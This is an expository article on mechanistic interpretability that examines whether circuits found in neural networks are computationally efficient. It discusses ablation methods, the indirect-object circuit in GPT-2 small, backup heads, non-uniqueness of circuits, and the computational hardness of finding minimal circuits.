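# Whether the circuits found by interpretability are computationally efficient

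## What a circuit is, and the different things "efficient" can mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs, much as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable source code. Developers design the training process, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network, but they don't write the procedures those numbers come to encode. Interpretability researchers isolate small parts of the network, called circuits, and try to identify the algorithm each one carries out. Whether a circuit is efficient depends on what "efficient" means, because the word covers several different measures and a circuit can be efficient by one but inefficient by another.

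### Weights, circuits and ablation

A neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common function is the ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights. The last layer gives a score, called a logit, to each possible answer, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities.

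Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer adds something to those numbers. Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current one. Blocks of ordinary neurons then process each token separately.

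One can draw all of this as a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for a specific behaviour. Researchers choose how large the nodes are, and may use whole attention heads or single neurons. This choice matters when discussing how much computation a circuit uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, so they may not be the natural parts of the computation.

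In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. They found an unusually clean circuit that closes a string with the same quotation mark that opened it. An early layer contains one neuron that is active on any quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

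Researchers test such a circuit by ablation, which means replacing a component's activity with an uninformative value: zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. Gao and colleagues set every node outside the circuit to its average, and the model still closed strings correctly. Performance collapsed when they ablated only the nodes inside the circuit.

Here, "mechanism" means the process by which a network produces a behaviour, whether or not anyone has found that process. A circuit is a researcher's proposal about where the mechanism lies.

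### One algorithm, many implementations

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that circuits which earlier researchers took for different algorithms are different implementations of the same one. The paper compares this to implementing breadth-first search, which explores a graph by visiting all the neighbours of a starting point, then all of their neighbours, and so on. One programmer may store the points still to be visited in a linked list and another in a queue, and the compiled code can differ a good deal although the algorithm is the same.

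The resources a computation uses depend mostly on how the network implements the algorithm. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, note that several circuits can implement any given algorithm, and these circuits may differ in how large their weights are or how many neurons they need. So "the network learned an efficient algorithm" can mean that the algorithm has few steps or that the network implements it with small weights or few neurons, and neither implies the other. However, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), which applies a well-known framework from cognitive science to these systems, acknowledges that neural networks blur the boundary between algorithm and implementation.

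### A fixed budget of arithmetic

Efficient software usually finishes sooner, but a simpler circuit does not make an ordinary transformer run faster. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mixture-of-Depths* that transformer language models spread their arithmetic uniformly over the input. Every token goes through every layer, and in an ordinary dense model (one whose weights are nearly all non-zero) the hardware multiplies by all the weights, including those irrelevant to the task. A common rule of thumb is that this takes about two operations per parameter per token. *Do VSR Models Generalize Beyond LRS3?* (2023), a paper on lip-reading models, applies this rule to its own training compute. A model with a billion parameters thus performs roughly two billion operations on a token, whether it closes the quotation with a nine-edge circuit or a large table of memorised cases. Attention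 adds further operations, and their number depends on the length of the input but not its content.

Some models are exceptions because their compute varies with the input. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) lists designs that let easy tokens leave the network early, send only some tokens through a given layer, or apply the same layers a variable number of times. Models that write out their reasoning before answering also use more compute on questions where they produce more tokens. But a better mechanism saves no time in a single pass through a standard dense model.

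What it can save is a share of something scarce inside the budget. Five such resources come up in the literature:

- Parameter norm, the overall size of the weights that a mechanism uses. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it needs little norm to produce a logit of a given size.
- Number of parts, meaning the components and connections that take part. The 12 nodes and 9 edges of the quotation circuit are a count of this kind.
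- Neurons or dimensions, the room that a mechanism takes up within a layer. Networks may represent or compute more things than they have neurons, an arrangement known as superposition, at the price of some interference between them.
- Sequential steps, the number of layers that have to act one after another. A chain of 30 dependent steps does not fit into one pass through 24 layers if each layer performs a single step.
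- Description length, the number of bits needed to state the mechanism exactly under a fixed code. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that every network has a trivial explanation, the full trace of its computation, which is always available and rarely concise.

The same papers also use "efficient" in two other senses, which should be set aside. One is the speed of the search for circuits. Rai and colleagues describe an automated method, ACDC, that removes connections one at a time and needs fresh runs of the model for each. Its successor, edge attribution patching, estimates the importance of all the connections from two forward passes and one backward pass. This makes the search far more efficient, but it has no bearing on whether the circuits it finds are computationally efficient.

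The other use of "efficient" concerns how much compute the whole model takes to run, and a model can be efficient in one sense but not the other. Gao and colleagues found circuits roughly 16 times smaller in their sparse models than in dense models of comparable quality, but they also describe the sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and deploy.

### Eight bits, several ways

A circuit can use little of one resource and a lot of another, as the parity of eight bits illustrates. Parity is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any single bit changes the parity, so any mechanism that computes it must use all eight bits.

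The crudest solution is a lookup table. Of the 256 possible inputs, 128 have odd parity, and the network has one unit for each, active only on that pattern. *Learning Algorithms via Neural Logic Networks* (2019) gives the general figure as 2ⁿ⁻¹ clauses for *n* bits. Each unit must connect to all eight inputs, for a total of 1,024 connections.

Counting takes much less computation. Eight ReLU units each receive *S*, the number of ones, and each has a different threshold, so their outputs are *S*, *S* − 1, *S* − 2 and so on, with negative values replaced by zero. The output unit adds these with weights 1, −2, 2, −2 and so on. With one bit on, the total is 1. With two it is 2 − 2 = 0, with three it is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and it keeps alternating up to eight. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (Peri, Febbe and Fanelli, 2026) proves, with a slightly different arrangement,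 that *N* hidden ReLU units in one layer are always enough for *N* bits.

A tree pairs off the bits instead of counting. It takes the exclusive or (XOR) of each pair, which is 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. It then does the same with the four results, and again with the two that remain. This takes seven XORs on three levels, and each XOR uses two hidden units with two connections per unit.

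| Mechanism | Hidden units | Connections into them | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 128 | 1,024 | 1 |
| Counting with thresholds | 8 | 64 | 1 |
| Tree of XORs | 14 | 28 | 3 |

Counting uses the fewest units, the tree uses the fewest connections, and both one-layer networks take fewer sequential steps than the tree. The table leaves out the unit that adds up each result. With it included, the tree has 21 units and 42 connections, and counting has 9 units and 72 connections, so the order stays the same.

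The tree has the fewest connections only among the networks compared so far. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) describes a network for parity that is never more than two units wide. The network divides the number of ones by eight, which gives a value between 0 and 1, and then applies the same step three times. Each step doubles a value x if it is at most 1/2 and otherwise replaces it with 2(1 − x). Three ones, for example, give 3/8, then 6/8, then 4/8, then 1. Odd counts always end at 1 and even counts at 0. By the conventions of the table, this network has 6 units, 20 connections and three levels, so it has fewer units and connections than the tree at the same depth.

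It also uses essentially the same algorithm as the network of thresholds (count the ones, then test whether the count is odd), but needs very different resources. It amplifies errors, which the table does not show, because each fold doubles any small error in the value it receives. An error at the start is eight times as large at the end.

*Improving Deep Learning through Automatic Programming* (2018) repeats a classic comparison of how the number of parameters grows with the number of bits. It grows quadratically for a network with one hidden layer and linearly for a network of logarithmic depth. It stays constant for a recurrent network, which can apply one XOR repeatedly. The recurrent solution is very short to describe, but it is also the slowest because it processes the bits one at a time.

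The number of units a circuit needs also depends on which operations are permitted. *Separating Circuits* (2021) presents Johan Håstad's theorem that, with only AND, OR and NOT gates and a fixed number of layers, the number of gates needed to compute parity grows faster than any fixed power of the number of bits. This limit doesn't apply to the eight threshold units, because a neuron can add its inputs.

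### From finding a circuit to explaining why it is there

Papers on circuits make claims of quite different strength, and it is easy to slide from one to the next. In rising order:

1. An analysis can find the circuit in the network.
2. The model uses the circuit to produce the behaviour.
3. The circuit is cheap in some stated resource.
4. Training selected the circuit because it is cheap.

Finding a circuit that performs a task does not by itself show how the model performs it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR and then enumerated its subgraphs. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another, so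 further tests are needed to show which one the model uses.

A small circuit also doesn't show by itself that the model is efficient. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines circuit discovery as the search for a *minimal* responsible part of the network, so its methods will tend to return small circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that the same weight can take part in many circuits, and it is not obvious how much of that weight's resource use to count toward each one. A claim of efficiency therefore needs to specify a resource and a level of performance, and preferably include a comparison with alternatives that perform equally well but use more of that resource.

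The claim that training selected a circuit for its efficiency is causal. It implies that training would have settled on something else if the circuit had been less efficient. Weight decay, a penalty in many training set-ups that keeps shrinking the weights, could plausibly cause such selection for parameter norm. Varma and colleagues argue that it favours whichever circuit produces the largest logits for a given norm. Usually no such penalty applies to the number of layers a circuit occupies or the length of its description, so efficiency in those respects would need another explanation.

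Training can also fail to find an efficient solution that exists. Peri and colleagues trained networks with 10 and 16 hidden units on parity problems of up to 17 bits, with every possible input in the training data. Their theorem shows that the 10-unit network can solve 10-bit parity exactly, but training did not find an exact solution. Extra neurons made a good solution easier to find. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) reports a similar result for three-bit parity, where four neurons are enough but training did not find a four-neuron solution.

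## Telling a mechanism the model uses from one an analysis merely finds

The amount of computation a circuit takes is evidence about a model only if the model uses that circuit. Suppose a network computes the parity of eight bits with a lookup table of 128 units, but eight of its other units would compute parity by counting if the rest of the network were removed. A search for small circuits might well return those eight. Concluding that the network computes parity with eight units would understate the number by a factor of 16, because the network still uses the table.

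There are at least three ways for a circuit to be present without producing the behaviour:

- A search can carve out a subnetwork that the intact model doesn't run. The units do the task once everything around them is gone, but in the whole model other signals swamp their output.
- A backup does the task only when another part fails or a researcher removes it.
- A leftover did the task earlier in training. A network that first memorised its examples and later learned a rule may keep traces of the memorised answers, too weak to affect what it does now.

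Running a circuit alone can't distinguish the mechanism the model uses from an unused one, such as a backup or a leftover from training, because all of them may perform well in isolation. Ablating an unused mechanism in the intact model should change very little. Researchers have to remove the main mechanism before they can find a backup, and they need saved copies of the model from earlier in training to identify a leftover, since the same components should have had a larger effect then.

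### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper examines how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". The paper measures performance by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

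Their circuit has 26 heads. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name-mover heads away from "John". The name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers lower the score of the right answer, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

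The blocks of ordinary neurons stayed on throughout. Removing any one block after the first left performance good, but removing all the blocks after the first left the model unable to do the task. The behaviour therefore takes more computation than the 26 heads perform.

Wang and colleagues set out criteria for judging such a circuit, and other researchers have since adapted them. In what follows, F is the average logit difference, M is the model, C is the circuit, and M∖K is the model with a set of heads K ablated.

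*Sufficiency*, which they call faithfulness, requires the circuit's performance, F(C), to be close to the full model's, F(M). The gap, |F(M) − F(C)|, was 0.46, and the circuit alone reached 87% of the model's performance.

*Necessity* is harder to define, because when two heads duplicate each other, removing either one changes nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore tested each head v after removing some other heads K from the circuit. Under this criterion, which they call minimality, v counts as necessary if, for some K, the gap between F(C∖K) and F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) is large. Every head passed, but the threshold was low enough to include heads that contributed about 1% of the model's logit difference.

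*Completeness* requires the circuit C and the full model M to behave similarly when the same components are removed from both, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of C. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits and answers if either of them does. A researcher who has found only one will measure perfect sufficiency. But when K is that whole circuit, C∖K is empty while M∖K still works through the second circuit, so the circuit fails the completeness test.

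Nobody can check every K, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they tried ten random subsets and then whole classes of heads. They then built K one head at a time, each time adding the head that widened the gap most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by their strictest test.

### Six circuits against a statistical yardstick

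A score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what an arbitrary piece of the model would score. Shi and colleagues (2024) supplied such reference points in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, so the correct circuits were known in advance. The other four came from trained models: the indirect-object circuit, a "greater-than" circuit that completes "from the year 1289 to the year 12" with a later year, an induction circuit that continues repeated sequences, and a docstring circuit that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

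Researchers have used three strict tests to check whether a model uses the circuit an analysis found. For equivalence, the circuit and the model should each score higher than the other on about half of the inputs. For independence, researchers remove the circuit and check whether the scores of what remains are still statistically related to the intact model's scores. If they are, something relevant lies outside the circuit. For minimality, every connection in the circuit should matter more than a random one added to it.

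| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Failing the equivalence test doesn't show that a circuit is much worse than the model. The test counts which of the two does better on each input, not by how much, so a circuit that is always slightly worse will fail. Passing shows only that the data don't contradict the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from it.

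They also ran easier tests, comparing the circuits with ones built from random paths through the model. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random ones containing 30%. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from the rest of the model. These circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, but the two from GPT-2 small still fall well short of the ideal that the word "circuit" suggests.

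### What each kind of ablation can hide

All of these results depend on what "removing" a component means.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Later layers may rely on the average value of that output, so zero ablation can make a component look essential to computing the answer when it only supplies a constant offset that keeps those layers within their normal range. Wang and colleagues also found the results of zero ablation noisy.

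Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of inputs, so it removes only what varies between them. This can hide a contribution that is the same on every input. For example, a head that signals "a name comes next" in all the test sentences would appear to do nothing. The result therefore depends on which sentences are averaged. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names so that the average would not retain the information that a name was repeated. The average may also be a value that the component never produces. For example, a neuron that is always +1 or −1 can average zero.

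**Resample ablation** replaces a component's value with its value on another input. The model does produce each of these values, but anything the two inputs have in common is preserved, as with mean ablation. Mixing values from two inputs can also be incoherent. Shi and colleagues found that, for the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, replacing the activity of the whole model did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This did not happen with zero ablation. A plausible reason is that a fully replaced model gives its normal output for the other prompt, while a partly replaced model combines signals from both prompts.

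Random-subset ablation can miss parts that matter only in combination. If a random subset includes each head with probability one half, it will include a given group of eight heads in only one of 256 draws on average. Ten draws will therefore probably not reveal a weakness that appears only when all eight are removed.

The effects of removed parts can also cancel out, whatever values replace those parts. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit that omitted the negative name movers and the backup heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. Some of the omitted heads lower the score and others can raise it, so their omissions probably offset each other. Removing whole classes of heads easily showed that the smaller circuit was less complete than the full one, although judged by sufficiency alone it would be the better circuit and need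 less computation.

Averaging over inputs allows another kind of cancellation. If the model's logit difference is 3 on every sentence, and the circuit's is 6 on half of them and 0 on the rest, both average 3.

**Worst-case evaluation** deals with this by looking for the inputs on which the circuit and the model disagree most. Using resample ablation, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found that the indirect-object and docstring circuits diverge from the model even on ordinary inputs from their own tasks. The greater-than circuit stayed closer to the model. But a worst case doesn't show how common such failures are, and it covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

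Researchers have not settled on one procedure. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. The studies differed in the replacement value, the word positions they ablated, and whether they ablated whole components or single connections, among other things. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on these choices as well as on the circuit. Using more than one kind of ablation partly guards against this dependence, as *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) does when it tests the indirect-object circuit with both mean and resample ablation.

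The choice between components and connections matters most for claims about how much computation a circuit uses. A researcher may use an automated search to select a few connections, then test the circuit with every outgoing connection of the components involved. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that this raised the apparent accuracy of their circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Reporting the small number of connections alongside the high accuracy would therefore combine measurements of two different circuits.

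### Many circuits for one behaviour

Several circuits can pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits for XOR in a network with 18 connections. Each connection can be kept or cut, which gives 262,144 combinations. There are only 16 possible truth tables for two bits, so it isn't surprising that more than one combination produces XOR's.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network whose activity matched an algorithm's intermediate steps. They counted a match only when changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

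The problem was worse in larger networks. As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This may be because a network with less spare capacity has less room for alternatives. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

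These counts come mainly from very small networks, and the circuit counts test only for sufficiency. Many of the 85 XOR circuits might fail a test of necessity in the intact network. Méloux and colleagues also report that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, so choosing the smallest candidate doesn't settle which mechanism the model uses.

The same reasoning applies to untrained networks. Thirty random numbers between −1 and 1 have about a billion subsets, and for almost any target in that range, some subset adds up to it with an error below a millionth. If 30 routes with random weights connect one unit to another, choosing which routes to keep can set the total connection to almost any desired value. With enough such choices, a search could assemble a working circuit from random weights, and all of the learning would have happened in the search. This risk is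 greatest for methods that choose connections by optimising performance on the task. A useful control is to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If it does nearly as well there, the circuit it found in the trained model is poor evidence of what training produced.

Makou and colleagues studied non-uniqueness in five real language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training data, and added a control condition that sampled tokens according to their frequency. They ran an automated circuit search three times for each of the five conditions on each model, which gave 75 circuits.

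The circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections, so the extra size is no evidence that the model uses more computation to copy rare words. Connections that the search had found for only one frequency band also helped on the others, and a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Swapping internal activity between bands left the computation working. Even repeated searches within one band returned different circuits.

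A negative result like this could mean that the tests are not sensitive enough. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to switch between copying from the prompt and recalling memorised pairs. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components, and the team's method detected the difference. The method would still miss specialisation at particular token positions or inside a single component.

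Some of the instability comes from which examples a researcher happens to use. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs a search many times on random subsets of the examples and keeps only the components selected in nearly every run. It proves that the result stays the same under a limited number of changes to the examples. If each run drops each example with probability 0.9, and a component must appear in more than 95% of the runs, the guarantee covers any five insertions, deletions or substitutions. On GPT-2 small, the stable circuits had up to 80% fewer connections at equal or higher accuracy, so a good part of a circuit's apparent size can be noise from the search. But stability doesn't establish that the model uses what is left, because a search can find the same unused subnetwork every time.

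### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Later heads had taken over the copying, and they selected the eight with the strongest effect as "backup name movers". This response to damage is called self-repair.

Self-repair undermines the simplest test of necessity, which is to ablate one part at a time. Suppose a primary part outputs P = 1, a backup outputs ReLU(1 − 2P), and the answer is their sum. In the intact network, the backup outputs 0 and the answer is 1. Removing the backup leaves the answer at 1. Removing the primary sets P to 0, so the backup outputs 1 and the answer is still 1. The answer falls to 0 only when both are removed. One-at-a-time ablation would therefore label both parts useless, although the primary produces the whole answer in the intact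 network. Methods that estimate importance from gradients also miss the backup, because a small change in P leaves its output at 0.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no score that uses only information about single components in the intact model can always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. To tell them apart, the paper measures the effect of ablating each head with the primary heads present and again with them removed, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grows.

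Gong and colleagues tried this on the indirect-object circuit, where the eight backups were already known. On their prompts, removing the three primary name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the primaries and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The new ranking placed a random backup above a random other head 94% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best score based on the intact model reached 67%. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the new ranking's figure dropped to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage their removal does.

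They then removed the primaries again while holding the top-ranked heads at their normal output. The logit difference fell sharply, which confirms that those heads carry out the repair. Adding them to the incomplete circuit roughly halved its incompleteness score, from 0.47 to 0.24. On eight other models from six families, circuits they completed this way did better than circuits completed with the same number of random heads.

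Other behaviours may have less backup elsewhere in the model. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studies how four models decide whether a sentence such as "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person or a thing. Qwen 3 4B reached 85% faithfulness with 1.74% of its connections, while the other three models needed between 7% and 13%. The same number of random connections restored almost nothing. Punzo and colleagues report that their circuits are necessary as well as sufficient, which would mean that the rest of the model can't fully replace them. They searched for the circuits only on sentence pairs that the model got right, about half of the total, so the result is little evidence of how the models handle the other half.

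### Is redundancy waste, insurance or an artefact?

Backups look wasteful because they take up weights and heads but add little to the answer in the intact model. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that they protect the model against the loss of other heads during training. Many models train with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, and a model that keeps working under dropout will have a lower training loss. Training would therefore favor backups, even though nothing fails at random once the model is in use. Researchers could test this by training the same model with and without dropout and comparing how well each version works after losing its primary heads.

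Some self-repair needs no backup, and that part of the model's robustness is a side effect of its design. Transformers rescale their internal activity to a standard size before each layer reads it. If that activity is (3, 4), with length 5, rescaling to length 1 turns the second number into 0.8. Deleting the 3 before rescaling turns it into 1 instead. The surviving signal grows by a quarter, although no component has changed what it does. Gong and colleagues describe this rescaling as a known component of self-repair, and their backup signal became clearer when they froze the rescaling.

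Parts of a circuit can also look redundant because researchers studied it on a narrow task. Wang and colleagues consider it unlikely that training would select perfectly redundant parts, but parts with different jobs may look redundant on one kind of sentence. Their eight backup heads behave differently from one another before the primary heads are removed. Four resemble ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the first mention of the subject, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. A head that tracks subjects is presumably useful in much text that has no indirect object.

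This affects how one counts a circuit's heads. The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads with the backups and 18 without them. The count of 18 is closer to what the intact model uses for these sentences, since the backups are heads it can draw on when something is missing. Neither count measures the computation for this task alone if the same heads also do other work.

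## How few parts a circuit needs

Whether the indirect-object circuit has 26 heads or 18 depends partly on how well it has to perform. Dropping heads makes a circuit smaller and usually makes it a worse copy of the model, so a size means something only at a stated level of faithfulness. Written out, the number of parts that a behaviour needs is

min |C| subject to D(M, C) ≤ ε

where |C| is the number of nodes or edges in the circuit C, D measures how far the circuit's outputs are from those of the model M, and ε is the largest gap the researcher will accept.

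The size of a circuit also depends on what counts as one part. Gao and colleagues count every non-zero weight as an edge. Researchers who study ordinary transformers often count everything an attention head sends to a later layer as one edge, and a whole block of neurons as one node. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) treats the search for small circuits as an optimisation problem. The method assigns each edge a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the edge carries its normal signal, and at 0 it carries the signal from a slightly altered prompt that has a different right answer. Training adjusts all the numbers at once to keep the circuit's outputs close to the model's while pushing most of the numbers to 0. On GPT-2, the resulting circuits had fewer than half as many edges as those found by earlier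 methods, at equal faithfulness. The model was the same, so the earlier counts were only upper bounds on the number of edges it needs, and the new counts are upper bounds too.

The same method found a circuit in Code Llama-13B for evaluating expressions such as "(True and False) or True". The circuit matched the full model with 0.04% of the edges. That is still roughly 1,550 of the graph's 3.88 million edges, and Bhaskar and colleagues could explain only fragments of the circuit.

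### Four grades of minimality

Papers often call a circuit "minimal", but the word covers properties of very different strength. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four, using a toy network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂. Its six parts compute the following:

- v₁ computes x₂
- v₂ and v₃ both compute x₁
- v₄ and v₅ both compute x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ computes x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

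The network's output is the XOR of all six. Equal bits cancel under XOR, so the output is always x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here only if it gives x₂ on all four possible inputs.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks it | v₁ to v₅ | 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | 3 |
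| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or combination of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ | 2 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network has fewer parts | v₁ | 1 |

In the three-part circuit, v₂ and v₃ cancel each other. Removing only one of them leaves an extra x₁ in the output, so each looks necessary, but removing both leaves the output unchanged. The two-part circuit needs both of its parts, since x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂ and neither part alone gives x₂, but a different circuit could compute x₂ with only one part.

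Most automated searches go through the parts in some order and drop each one whose removal does little damage. Hadad and colleagues show that a single pass guarantees only the weakest grade of minimality. Repeating the pass until it drops no more parts gives local minimality. A single pass is enough for subset-minimality if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

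The XOR network isn't monotonic, because adding v₂ to the faithful circuit v₁ makes it unfaithful. Trained models probably aren't monotonic under the usual measures either, since some of their parts, such as the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit, work against the right answer.

Hadad and colleagues get monotonicity by requiring the circuit to stay faithful across a region of inputs and for any values the removed parts take within a stated range. The range must cover the inputs of interest and allow values from different inputs to mix. Putting a part back then only fixes it at a value already in that range, so the circuit stays faithful.

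Such guarantees take much longer to compute, and they change the number of parts in the circuit. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, certifying the first condition alone, that the circuit tracks the model throughout a small region around each input, took about ten minutes per circuit. A search that checked only sampled inputs took 0.3 seconds. Its circuits had 12.6 neurons on average, against 15.8 for the certified search, partly because they had to meet a weaker requirement. Only 19% of them tracked the model throughout the region.

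The three criteria from the indirect-object study don't guarantee the smallest circuit either. Niels and Iván found that a circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal by the study's definitions even when a smaller circuit also meets them. Suppose, for example, that a model sums three parts that contribute 1, 1 and −1, so it outputs 1. The whole model, taken as a circuit, is trivially faithful and complete, and it counts as minimal because removing any part changes the output by 1. But the first part alone also outputs 1, so it is faithful. Removing that part leaves 0 in the circuit and 1 − 1 = 0 in the model, so this one-part circuit is also complete, and it can't be made smaller.

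Niels and Iván also report that removing parts can turn an incomplete circuit into a complete one. In the same sum, the first two parts together output 2, which is wrong, and removing the second part corrects the output.

### Why the smallest circuit is rarely known

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that for many versions of the circuit discovery problem, no search can be both fast and reliable, under standard assumptions. They study multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks without attention. One of their questions is whether such a network contains a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one input.

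This problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Requiring the circuit to agree with the network on every possible input makes the problem harder, because even checking one circuit can mean testing exponentially many inputs.

Searching for a circuit remains hard even in shallow networks, and even when the search is limited to small circuits. No efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Counting the sufficient circuits in a network is also intractable, so a researcher can't easily tell whether there were many to find or only a few.

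Quasi-minimal circuits are comparatively easy to find for a given input. The whole network works and the empty one fails, so if neurons are removed in a fixed order, some removal must turn a working circuit into a broken one. A binary search finds such a removal among 2,000 neurons in about 11 checks. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the harder problems. That would explain why the circuits it finds can contain many superfluous parts.

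These are worst-case results, and trained networks could have some structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the evidence so far is against it. They also leave open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit when its size doesn't matter.

A lower bound can sometimes prove that a particular circuit is as small as possible. When faithfulness is monotonic, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If {a, b}, {c, d} and {e} are all blocking sets, for instance, every faithful circuit has at least three parts. In their small image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues listed blocking sets of up to three parts and calculated the fewest parts needed to include at least one from each set. Some of the circuits found by a simple one-pass search had exactly that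 many parts, which proves that they were as small as possible. For circuits in language models, researchers usually have only an upper bound on the number of parts needed.

### Networks trained to have few connections

Gao and colleagues changed how the model is trained instead of how its circuits are found. After every training update, their procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks gradually, usually over the first half of training, until about one weight in a thousand is left in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over hundreds of channels, so training has to put each computation in fewer places.

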